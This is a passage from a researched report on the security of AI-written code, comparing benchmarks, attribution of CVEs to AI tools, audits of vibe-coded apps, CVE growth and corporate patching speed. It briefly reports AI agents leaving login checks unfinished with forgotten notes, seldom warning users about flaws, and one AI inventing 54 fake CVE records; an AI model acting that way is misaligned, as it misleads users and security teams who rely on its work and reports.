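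The experiment shows that automatic revision can make good code less secure, but its design makes revision look worse than it is. The code started with no known flaws, so by the study's measure its security could only stay the same or get worse. Most real code has flaws that a revision might remove. New features also mean more code, and Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities increased with complexity. A human who added ten features in a row without review would probably introduce some flaws too, but the experiment included no humans for comparison. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 37.6% figure is weak evidence about current agents.

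### Is AI-written code worse than human code?

The common claim that 40% of AI-written code is vulnerable comes from Pearce and colleagues (2022), who tested GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completed code as a programmer typed. According to the summary by Shukla and colleagues, about 40% of 1,689 programs had vulnerabilities, and the rate was around 50% in C. Pearce and colleagues also found that a secure or vulnerable example in the prompt changed the security of Copilot's code. Sun and colleagues later measured a similar effect in agents.

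Programmers using Copilot in 2022 saw each suggestion as it appeared, whereas coding agents now write whole features, run them and correct their own errors before anybody looks at the code. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to current code. It is close to Veracode's latest failure rate of 38%, but the two tests used different tasks and flaw types.

Perry and colleagues (2023) came closer to a comparison with human-written code by having some people write code with an AI assistant and others without. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and often believed it was secure. Assistants have improved greatly since then, so people who use them may no longer write less secure code. Misplaced confidence could matter more now, because people read less of the code they accept and agents seldom warn them about flaws.

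Even that study compared people with and without help. Neither it nor the newer benchmarks compared people with an agent working alone. Sun and colleagues chose the 20 places in their C and C++ tasks because earlier developers had written a flaw at each one. Agents often filled them in safely, but this doesn't show that agents write safer code than people, because the human score is zero by design. Benchmarks built around traps that AI models often miss are instead unfair to the models.

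A fair test would give professional programmers and agents the same specifications, say nothing about security to either, and run the same attacks on the results. It should also account for time. If an agent finishes in ten minutes what takes a person two days, a company can use some of the time saved to review the agent's code, so the test should compare that reviewed code with the person's. Without a test like this, it is reasonable to say that AI-written code is often insecure, but not that it is less secure than the human code it replaces.

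### From failed tasks to flawed products

The 38% failure rate in Veracode's test applies only to the security-sensitive parts of a product, when the developer gives no security instructions and nobody checks the result. Every task in the test can be completed in a way that introduces a vulnerability, whereas much ordinary code, such as a function that formats a date, gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how much AI-written code is vulnerable overall.

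But a product can have many such parts. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of them, a product with 50 will have 2.5 flaws on average and, if the mistakes are independent, a 92% chance of at least one. An agent with a 1% error rate would still leave at least one flaw in about 39% of such products. If the agent instead repeats the same mistakes, as *Last Secure Code Benchmark* suggests, more products will be free of flaws, but the rest will contain the same flaw in several places, and one search may find all of them.

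Some flaws also take much less work to catch than others. Veracode's results include only flaws that its scanner can detect, so a company that ran the same scanner before release would find them all, although somebody would still have to sort out the false alarms. The amount of skilled labour a product needs depends more on the flaws that get past both a scanner and a set of prepared attacks, and those can't be measured with these tests.

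Staffing needs depend as much on the amount of code as on its quality. In the earlier example of a company whose coding agents doubled its output, flaws per line had to fall by more than 37.5% for the same five engineers to keep up. The average failure rate Veracode measured fell from 45% in 2025 to 38% in October 2026, a drop of about 16%. If the company's agents improved only that much while its output doubled, its engineers would get about 135 findings a month and could fix 100.

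## Vulnerabilities traced to AI in public code and vulnerability records

To learn how many AI-introduced flaws reach products that people use, researchers search public code and vulnerability records for flaws in AI-written code. Tests that give an AI set coding tasks can't measure this. Researchers have found many such flaws, but it is often unclear whether a person or an AI wrote a given line, and different methods of deciding give very different results.

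### How the Vibe Security Radar attributes a flaw

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar starts from the repair of a known flaw and works backwards:

1. **Find the fix.** The software collects security advisories (public notices of flaws, some without a CVE number) from several databases and looks for the commit that repaired each flaw.
2. **Trace the flaw.** It runs git blame, a command that identifies the commit that last changed each line, on the code that the fix replaced.
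3. **Look for an AI tool.** It checks that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. **Check the cause.** A language model studies the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether the AI-signed commit introduced it.

The last step is necessary because git blame finds only the latest change to a line. If an agent reformatted a line that a person wrote years ago, git blame will point to the agent. Georgia Tech SSLab estimates that about 80% of the cases kept after a first screening are correct. An AI agent with access to the project's history then investigates those cases in more depth.

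The Radar found 6 AI-linked flaws among those disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. It had found about 18 from May to December 2025. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates the total of 74 to 20 March, so the March figure covers less than three weeks. By 24 March the total was 78, of which 43 were critical or high-severity. The dashboard's coverage ends there, and Georgia Tech does not appear to have published a later total.

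The rise is steep, but the numbers are small enough that a single project can noticeably change them. Five of the ten most recent cases on Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard came from the AI agent OpenClaw. The monthly figures also count cases by disclosure date, so a jump in March doesn't mean AI tools wrote worse code that month.

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 March cases, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Aether and Cursor for one each. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code appears so often mostly because it "always leaves a signature". Copilot's suggestions, which a programmer accepts while typing, leave no trace in the commit. Claude Code also accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub by early 2026. Ranking the tools by safety would require dividing each tool's flaws by the amount of code it wrote, and researchers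 know neither number for Copilot's suggestions.

Researchers could use weaker signs of AI, such as an instruction file for a coding agent, but these would produce more false matches. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI's role in security fixes, treats such a file as evidence that a project is ready for agents or uses them, but not that an agent wrote particular lines of code.

### Is the true number five to ten times higher?

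Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories and relied heavily on AI for its code. Its developers had removed most of the AI signatures, so the Radar could confirm only around 20 cases.

If AI wrote the faulty code in all 300 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, the Radar found one in fifteen. If the true number is five to ten times what the Radar found, AI introduced between a third and two-thirds of them. Either is possible, but OpenClaw is a poor basis for estimating how many the Radar missed elsewhere. The other 54 or so cases came from projects that had left at least some signatures in place, and the Radar may miss far fewer there. If it missed none outside OpenClaw, the total would be about 350 at most, and OpenClaw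 would account for the difference between that and the published 74.

The Radar also misses flaws, regardless of signatures, when it finds no fix to trace. It had found one for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned by 24 March. If AI-introduced flaws were equally common among the rest, the total would rise from 78 to about 325. A multiplier of five to ten is therefore plausible, but it is an informed guess. Researchers could test it by asking the developers behind a random sample of recent flaws how they wrote the code.

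Zhao also argues that the low count can't be a sign of safe code. He told The Register that if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 public vulnerabilities while Claude Code alone appeared in 4% of commits, AI-written code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he doesn't find credible. He is right that missing signatures hide many cases, but timing could also explain much of the gap. Most flaws disclosed in a given month entered the code long before. In the OpenBSD study, half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and Claude Code did not exist until 2025. Even if AI-written code were as flawed as human code, its share of disclosed flaws would stay well below its share of new commits for years.

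Because of that delay, the Radar's count would keep rising for some time even if developers stopped using AI tools today. People would still be finding flaws in code that AI had already written.

### Recognising AI code by its style

Georgia Tech says its next step is to identify AI-written code from its variable names, function structure and error handling. This would help with projects that remove signatures, but an earlier attempt suggests that identifying code this way is difficult.

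Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined five existing detectors of AI-written text and applied them to changes made from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. They concluded that people had introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities, that AI-introduced flaws were about as severe as human ones, and that 87% of the AI flaws could be attacked over a network, compared with 81% of the human ones.

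The detector isn't accurate enough to support these conclusions. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human-written and AI-written files. It had a precision of 0.716 and caught 72% of the AI-written files, so it also labelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI. At that error rate, it would report an AI share of 29% in a project that had never used AI. It reported shares of only 25% for Java and 27% for C, so its error rate on real projects must differ from its error rate in the test by an unknown amount. The human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so they may differ from recent human code as much as they do from AI code.

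Other results also look wrong. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution to code at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of that November. In one of their analyses, AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed in every programming language, but in another it fixed the larger share for most of 2022 and 2023. People probably did introduce most of the flaws, as the study found, because so much of the code is old, but the detector is so inaccurate that its results add little evidence for this.

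### Scanning code that people credit to AI

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, identified AI-generated code from developers' own statements. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot", removed duplicates and documents, and ran the CodeQL scanner on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. They report analyzing 7,703 files and finding no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them, although their tables contain several other totals.

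| Files | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 10,387 | All ten programming languages, after filtering |
| 7,703 | Python, JavaScript and TypeScript |
| 7,696 | Files that the scanner examined |
| 7,580 | The 7,696 minus 116 with syntax errors |
| 7,117 | The 7,703 minus 586 where the search words were not in a comment |

The scanner found a listed weakness in 861 files. That is 12.1% of 7,117 files, which matches the published figure of 87.9% without a listed weakness. But the average in the results table is 11.4%, which is 861 out of 7,580. The rates for individual languages also match the larger total, so some of the 861 may be files that the researchers meant to exclude. The share of files written by each AI tool is based on a third total, 10,387. ChatGPT wrote 91.5% of those files, but about 95% of the files that the scanner examined.

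These differences are small, but one comparison between tools may be backwards. Schreiber and Tippe report that Copilot's Python code had one weakness per 1,739 lines and ChatGPT's had one per 399, and suggest that Copilot might be the better choice for secure Python. Dividing their total lines by their total weaknesses gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order. The published figures may be averages across files, which a few long files with a single weakness each could raise.

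The count of "vulnerabilities" is also too broad. The scanner's rules cover poor code quality as well as security, and the CWE catalogue includes many mistakes that an attacker can't use. In Copilot's Python code, 57% of the listed weaknesses were values that the program stored and never used, and others were dead code, which never runs. But scanners also miss many real flaws, so the true share of vulnerable files could be higher or lower than 12%. The files predate coding agents, and the study has no human-written files for comparison.

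*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits with an AI tool's signature from 6,299 GitHub repositories, scanning each changed file before and after the commit. It counted an issue as AI-introduced only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were "code smells", signs of untidy code that may make later work harder. The other 52,000 or so were functional bugs and security problems.

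Of the issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of their project. Most had gone, which is useful for judging how fast flaws accumulate. Developers may not have noticed and repaired them, since an issue also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the code around it. Much of the code was also less than a year or two old, so some of the remaining issues may still disappear.

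How dangerous AI's changes look also depends on which ones researchers select. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined what it calls "silent" pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents and found that 98.5% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 security-related AI pull requests, and the scanner flagged 22% of the 69 from Copilot that were still open.

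### An audit of vibe-coded applications

Vibe coding means describing an application to an AI and letting it write the program, usually without reading the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for such applications among projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from a description. They kept a project only if its first commit, at least 90% of its commits and at least 90% of its lines of code were attributed to an AI. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. Half were built in little more than a week.

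Of the 984 web applications that were running on the public internet, the researchers picked 200 at random and audited them in four stages:

| Stage | Reports or flaws left |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 11,150 |
| Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| An AI agent traces the code and tries a harmless attack | 1,287 |
| Two researchers check each one independently | 1,186 |

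They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%, and rated two-thirds of the flaws critical or high. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed customers' information and let an attacker take over its server. If the other 784 running applications are similar, the whole group has about 5,800 flaws.

This is stronger evidence than a scanner's count because the researchers checked that an attacker could exploit each flaw on the live site. To look for missed flaws, two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results, and they found nothing new. The researchers' own audit is encouraging about staff time, since AI did most of the sorting and 92% of the candidates that reached human reviewers were real flaws. But two people with security expertise still had to review each of the 1,287 candidates.

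Many of the flaws came from decisions about the whole application, which tests of single functions rarely cover. In one application, the agent let users log in without checking their passwords. It left a note to add the check once the database had a password field, but never added it. Another agent added an access check to new parts of a program but left 11 older entry points open. Forgotten notes like the first agent's accounted for 50 flaws, and incomplete changes like the second agent's accounted for 110. The largest group, 63% of the flaws, arose because neither the user nor the agent recognised what security the application needed.

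The 91% applies to applications that an AI wrote almost entirely and that someone then put online, often after a few days' work. It shouldn't be applied to software companies that review AI-written code. The study also has no human-written applications for comparison, and small websites built in a hurry have never been very secure. Deng and colleagues list industry figures that show broken access control in 3.7% of applications, compared with 64% in their study, but they warn against comparing the figures directly because the methods differ so much.

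The audit found 15 times as many flaws in 200 applications as the Radar had traced in all its advisories. The two results are compatible because hardly anyone requests a CVE number for a small website that only its maker runs. When such flaws do get a record, it can cover many sites, as CVE-2025-48757 does for weak database access rules behind sites that Lovable generated. By early 2026, Lovable reported that its users were creating more than 100,000 applications a day. Most owners of these sites have no security staff, so the flaws add little to any company's backlog but may remain unfixed indefinitely.

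### How much more code is there?

The number of AI-introduced flaws also depends on how much extra code AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

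The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used the tools and kept rising with experience. The researchers compared developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and under their strictest controls attributed a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

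Code review did not keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did. The remaining human reviewers, who might notice a missing length check, increasingly approved changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is good evidence that the extra code mostly worked, but poor evidence that it was secure. Developers revert a change when it visibly breaks something, usually soon after they accept it, and a security flaw breaks nothing until somebody attacks it. The SQL injection in Ghost survived for several major versions, and when the developers learned of it, they replaced a few lines and kept the feature. A count of reverts would have missed the flaw both before and after its discovery. Fewer careful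 reviews could even lower the revert rate, since people can't undo a mistake that nobody has noticed. If the rate stays flat while output doubles, the number of bad changes also doubles.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A flaw in unreleased code can't harm users, so exposure may be growing more slowly than the amount of code. But the number of releases is a crude measure of exposure, because one release can contain twice as much new code as the last.

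### Why the number of CVE records has jumped

The CVE Program had published 93,450 records in 2026 by 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It published roughly 48,000 in all of 2025, by widely reported counts. At the 2025 pace, it would have published about 41,000 by 9 November, about 52,000 fewer than it did.

The Radar's figures suggest that AI-introduced flaws account for only a small part of the increase. If its March pace of 35 cases in 20 days had continued until 9 November, it would have found about 470 in 2026, or 0.5% of the year's records. Multiplying by ten, the top of Zhao's range, gives 4,700, or about 9% of the increase. The pace may well have risen after March, but it would have had to increase many times for AI-written code to be the main cause of the increase.

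Each of the other possible causes should leave a different trace in the records.

| Cause | What the records should contain if it dominates |
|---|---|
| More code, much of it by AI | Flaws that entered the code recently |
| Better search, by AI or people | Many flaws that are years old |
| More organisations issuing records, or looser rules | Records for products or kinds of bug that seldom had them before |
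| Invented flaws | Records that nobody can reproduce |

Better search is the most likely main cause of the rise in CVEs. The surges of findings in Firefox and the Linux kernel came largely from AI searches of existing code. The timing also fits, since both AI search and the CVE total grew sharply in 2026. But few CVE records can be tied to a particular AI. VulnCheck credits 442, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, and people who use a model to find a flaw don't have to mention it.

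Changes in who issues CVE records raised the total in earlier years. The Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gives one to almost any bug fix that might affect security, which adds thousands of records a year. That change came too early to explain much of the jump between 2025 and 2026. Newer changes in how records are issued, such as Mozilla's decision to stop grouping memory-safety flaws under one number, are more relevant to the jump, though Firefox is only one product. The total was also rising long before AI models were good at finding flaws, and NIST's workload has grown since 2020 as a result.

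Some records describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The invented records still reached the US government's vulnerability database. They hardly affect a total of 93,450, but security teams may spend hours looking for a flaw that isn't there, and nobody knows how many other invented records the catalogue contains.

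Researchers could measure the causes of the surge by dating the flaws in a random sample of the year's records, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. The Radar already finds the commit that introduced each flaw it can trace, whether or not the commit has an AI tool's signature. If most of those commits are several years old, the surge should ease as the flaws in old code are found. If many are from 2025 and 2026, it should last as long as companies keep adding code at this rate.

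## How fast companies fix vulnerabilities

Companies have to write repairs for flaws in their own software. For flaws in software they bought or downloaded, they install the supplier's patch on every machine that needs it. They are fixing more flaws of both kinds than they used to, but they are still falling behind.

### Repairing their own software

HackerOne runs programmes through which outside researchers report flaws to companies, often for a reward. Its co-founder Rice (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that researchers submitted 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, the same share as before, so valid reports also grew by around 76%. Companies fixed only 19% more flaws than a year earlier, but their median time to fix a critical flaw fell to less than 15 days.

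A company that fixes its worst flaws first can get faster at critical repairs even while its backlog grows. Suppose that a year ago a company received 100 valid findings a month and fixed them all. At HackerOne's usual proportions, about 27 would have been critical or high severity. The company now receives 176 a month, and the critical or high share has risen to 32%, or 56 findings. It can fix 119 a month. If it fixes all 56 serious flaws, it has time for only 63 of the other 120. The backlog grows by 57 a month, but no serious flaw waits longer than before.

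The median repair time could also make companies look faster than they are, because people usually calculate it from finished repairs, which leaves out every critical flaw that is still open.

The gap between 76% and 19% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the valid share had slipped from 26% to 24%, both "roughly" a quarter, valid findings would have risen by 62%. March was also a record month, and companies would have fixed many of that month's flaws in April or later. HackerOne sells a service for checking reports and fixing flaws faster, which Rice recommends at the end of the article, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. Rice says the backlog is the largest ever but gives no figure for it.

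Rice attributes the increase to large numbers of human researchers using AI to test more targets, not to one powerful model. The increase therefore comes mostly from finding more vulnerabilities. The figures don't show whether people or AI wrote the faulty code.

### Installing other companies' patches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches. In 31% of them, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time. Stolen passwords and other credentials accounted for 13%. Tod Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, points out on the blog of the security company runZero (2026) that 69% of breaches began some other way. A company that patched every vulnerability immediately would still have to deal with most of the ways attackers get in.

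Verizon also examined how companies handle the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch. Together these figures suggest that organisations did about as much patching as before. An organisation that once fixed 38 flaws out of 100 would now fix 39 out of 150. (This is only a rough check, because it combines a median with an overall percentage.)

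AI can't have caused much of this decline. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Companies were already behind on fixing vulnerabilities when the surge began.

Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, supplied data for Verizon's report. Its own 2026 report, *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, gives a more detailed breakdown of data from over 10,000 organisations. Each record is one known exploited flaw on one machine, so a single flaw in Windows can produce thousands of records at one company.

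| Known exploited flaws, counted per machine | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Closed | 285.1 million | 480.2 million |
| Median time from detection to repair, closed records only | 9 days | 9 days |
| Still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Still open after 364 days | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The number of closed records rose by 68%, far more than the 19% increase in fixes at HackerOne. Part of the growth came from Qualys covering more machines and organisations. Installing patches is also easier to scale up than writing them, because one administrator can send the same update to thousands of computers, whereas each flaw in a company's own code needs its own repair. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, argues in *Security Stagflation* that reports are rising while repair productivity stagnates. That describes HackerOne's customers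 better than it describes patch installation.

The number of open records more than quadrupled, from 10.7 million to 47.1 million. Qualys attributes the increase to volume, because the median repair took nine days in both years. Late detection seems to have contributed too. One week after CISA listed a flaw, 68.1% of records were still open in 2025, up from 60.0%. One week after a company detected the flaw on its own machine, the share still open had risen less, from 58.3% to 60.2%. Companies had also patched a smaller share of machines before CISA listed the flaw (12.1%, down from 16.6%). More repair staff would not help a company that doesn't know which of its machines have the flaw.

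Even at their best, companies fix only 30–40% of these flaws in the first week after detection, which Verizon suggests may be close to a "speed of light" for patching. But the limit is less fixed than that comparison implies, because it depends heavily on how a product receives its updates, which suppliers and customers can change. Qualys found that the median repair consistently took less than 14 days for laptops and other devices that people use directly, while one flaw in Cisco's software for network equipment took 232 days. Such equipment often needs a manual update and planned downtime. Slow patching is still common. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched on average, with software development tools the worst.

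### One flaw in ten each month

Verizon and Qualys counted only flaws that attackers were known to use. The best-known baseline for vulnerabilities in general is Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol 3*, which studied about 300 organisations before AI could find flaws in large numbers. It compared the number of open flaws at each organisation with the number it closed in an average month. The typical organisation, whatever its size, closed about one in ten of its open flaws a month. The number of open flaws accounted for 93% of the variation in the number closed (R² = 0.93, with both numbers on a logarithmic scale).

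Later studies found similar rates. Vumetric's *Only 10% of vulnerabilities are remediated each month* (2022) describes research on 1.6 million organisations, which also typically fixed about 10% a month. GRC Outlook cites a later volume in the Cyentia series, which covered about 500 organisations and found a rate of 15%.

If a company really fixed a constant share of its open flaws each month, its backlog could not grow forever. At 10% a month, it would level off at ten times the number of new findings a month. If findings then rose by 76%, the backlog would also rise by 76% and stop there, with half of the increase in the first seven months. This is much less alarming than the fixed-capacity queue described earlier, where the backlog grows endlessly.

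But Cyentia compared different companies and didn't show what happens when one company suddenly gets more findings. A large company has more machines and flaws than a small one, but it also has more staff to fix them, whereas a company whose findings double in a year still has the same staff. In Qualys' data, closures nearly kept pace with the extra work, while at HackerOne they fell far behind. Assuming that a company closes a constant share of its findings is therefore reasonable for routine patches, but not for repairs that engineers have to write.

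Cyentia Institute found that the top performers fixed more than twice as many flaws as the average firm. Suppliers made an even bigger difference, with firms typically taking 15 times longer to patch half of their flaws in products from Oracle, HP and IBM than in Microsoft products.

### Why a large backlog can be mostly harmless

Attackers never use most of the flaws in a backlog. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in those months. Other counting methods give similarly small shares.

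| Source | Exploited flaws | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 495 newly exploited | All new CVE records | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, AI-discovered flaws | 14 | 1,061 flaws credited to AI | 1.3% |
| Qualys, 2025 | 357 that attackers used remotely, with working attack code | 48,172 new flaws | 0.74% |
| CISA's list, February 2026, as counted by Qualys | 1,517 | 315,354 CVE records of all years | 0.48% |

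These shares are lower than the just under 6% mentioned earlier, partly because that figure covers flaws exploited at any time. VulnCheck's 1.4% is a ratio between two groups that only partly overlap. About three in ten of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year, and some flaws published in 2026 will join the list later. None of the counts include attacks that nobody noticed.

Even an exploited flaw threatens only some of the companies that have it. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited flaws were each seen in attacks on at most 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% were seen in attacks on more than one in ten.

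The danger has grown much more slowly than the number of flaws. VulnCheck counted 10% more newly exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while CVE records rose by 45%. If that continues, companies' backlogs will keep growing, but a smaller share of the flaws in them will be dangerous. Companies would have to do more work to find the dangerous flaws, but the number of urgent repairs would grow more slowly than the backlog.

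### Choosing what to fix first

Many companies rank flaws by CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, objects that a severity score measures only how bad an attack could be. A flaw rated 9.8 that nobody attacks can wait longer than a flaw rated 7.2 that criminals have just started using. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and it works best when combined with a severity score.

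Neither score accounts for a particular company's systems. A serious flaw may be in a feature the company has switched off, or on a machine that no outsider can reach. A third kind of method therefore adds questions about where the software runs.

The US government adopted such a method in June 2026. In a directive called BOD 26-04, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to put off low-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists its four criteria:

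- whether outsiders can reach the machine
- whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them

The new deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether attackers have already got in. CISA's previous deadlines were usually two or three weeks, with little explanation of the exceptions, according to runZero. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so it is too early to know whether they can.

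The Ghost vulnerability shows a weakness of this approach. From the day GitHub published the record, the vulnerability met every criterion on any public Ghost site except known exploitation. It could meet that one only after an attacker had exploited it against a victim and someone had noticed. CISA's list can also miss attacks for a long time. VulnCheck keeps vulnerable machines online to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 of the newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61 flaws.

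Acting on evidence about attacks seems to help. Cyentia found that organisations that did so closed high-risk flaws nearly twice as fast as others. These organisations are probably better run in other ways too, so the method may explain only part of the difference.

### How quickly attackers arrive

A company that fixes only the flaws attackers are using needs time to react, and it may have less of it than before. On 5 November 2026, the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, fixed a flaw that let people log in without a valid password. On Alpine Linux and some similar systems, any password longer than 256 characters could open an account that was not supposed to accept passwords at all. The first attack came less than nine hours after the CVE record appeared, according to *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*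 (Markovic, 2026).

This is another old flaw that AI discovered. People created it through the combination of two programming decisions, made in 2012 and 2016, and a researcher found it using swarms of AI agents. After the discovery, companies had only hours to react.

However, the evidence of attacks on OpenSSH is thin. The security firm Previdian had counted eight attempts, all from one address against one machine that it had set up as a trap. One attempt did gain full control of the machine. Previdian's founder said that AI was making attackers faster, but also that this flaw was "particularly trivial to exploit". An attack can come in nine hours when the attacker needs only a long password, but most flaws take more work to exploit.

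Broader data on attack times are mixed. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE record to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, close to the 23.6% that VulnCheck reported for 2024 in *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The number of flaws attacked within 31 days has stayed at about 200, so the lower median comes mainly from attacks after the first month. A company that patches within 43 days has a fair chance of being ready for those attacks.

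Qualys cites a far more alarming Google estimate that the average time to exploit was *minus* seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. A few extreme cases can greatly shift such an average. Attackers used one Windows flaw 182 days before anyone disclosed it. If they exploited ten other flaws ten days after disclosure, the average for all eleven would be about minus seven days, even though companies would have had time to patch ten of them. The estimate also leaves out the roughly 99% of flaws that nobody exploits.

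Qualys also studied 52 prominent flaws and found that the average organisation patched 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. This compares the average defender with the fastest attacker. The first attack often hits a few chosen targets, and most victims are attacked later, as the 700 Ghost sites were in the three months after the patch. Quick patching would have saved many of them, but it can't stop attacks that start before a patch exists, as happened with half of the 52 flaws.

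AI will probably shorten these times further, as the experiment on Firefox patches suggested, but it had not drastically shortened them in general by mid-2026. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours", but that press release accompanied data from 2025 and earlier. VulnCheck warned that much of the AI-written attack code published in 2025 didn't work, according to CIO Dive.

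### Two companies' accounts

Frederic Bull, the security officer of the software company Gremlin, told Zorz (2026) in *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* that his team had processed just over nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff. He said that more people were not the answer to the risks AI creates. Gremlin now prefers to hire people with enough experience to notice when an AI is confidently wrong.

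If Gremlin's team was fully busy before, the time it spends on each vulnerability must have fallen to about a ninth, for example from an hour to less than seven minutes. That is plausible for some tasks. "Processing" a vulnerability can mean writing a repair, installing a routine update, or deciding that the flaw doesn't affect the company. A team could process nine times as many by getting much better at dismissing irrelevant ones, which would be useful, but it might not repair the rest any faster.

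Becky Palmer, head of security at the insurer National Life Group, expects the work to grow further. In September, Palmer predicted that the following six months would probably bring more vulnerability discoveries than the previous thirty years (Zorz, 2026, *National Life Group CISO expects more vulnerabilities in six months*).

Taken literally, this means finding flaws at more than 60 times the average rate of the past 30 years. The CVE catalogue held about 315,000 records in February 2026, so matching that total in six months would take more than 52,000 new records a month. The actual rate was about 5,900 a month in the first half of 2026 and about 13,500 a month from July to 9 November, based on the year's total on that date. The public catalogue is very unlikely to grow that much in time. The forecast could still come true for flaws that companies find in their own software and never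 publish.

Bull's account of work already done is compatible with Palmer's prediction about future work. A ninefold increase in capacity would more than cover the growth that HackerOne measured but fall far short of what Palmer expects. National Life Group also uses automation in its security operations centre, where AI agents close four out of five cases without passing them to a person, though these cases are alerts rather than flaws to repair.

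If Gremlin's figure is right, a company can process many more vulnerabilities without hiring, so not every company needs staff in proportion to its findings. But one company's account can't show how common this is, because a company that has fallen far behind has little reason to tell a journalist. A better test would follow a random group of companies, some of which adopt AI tools earlier than others, and count the flaws they actually fix and the patches they later have to withdraw.

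### When a patch breaks something

A patch can break a working system, so companies test patches before installing them. A company that wants to patch faster may be tempted to test less.

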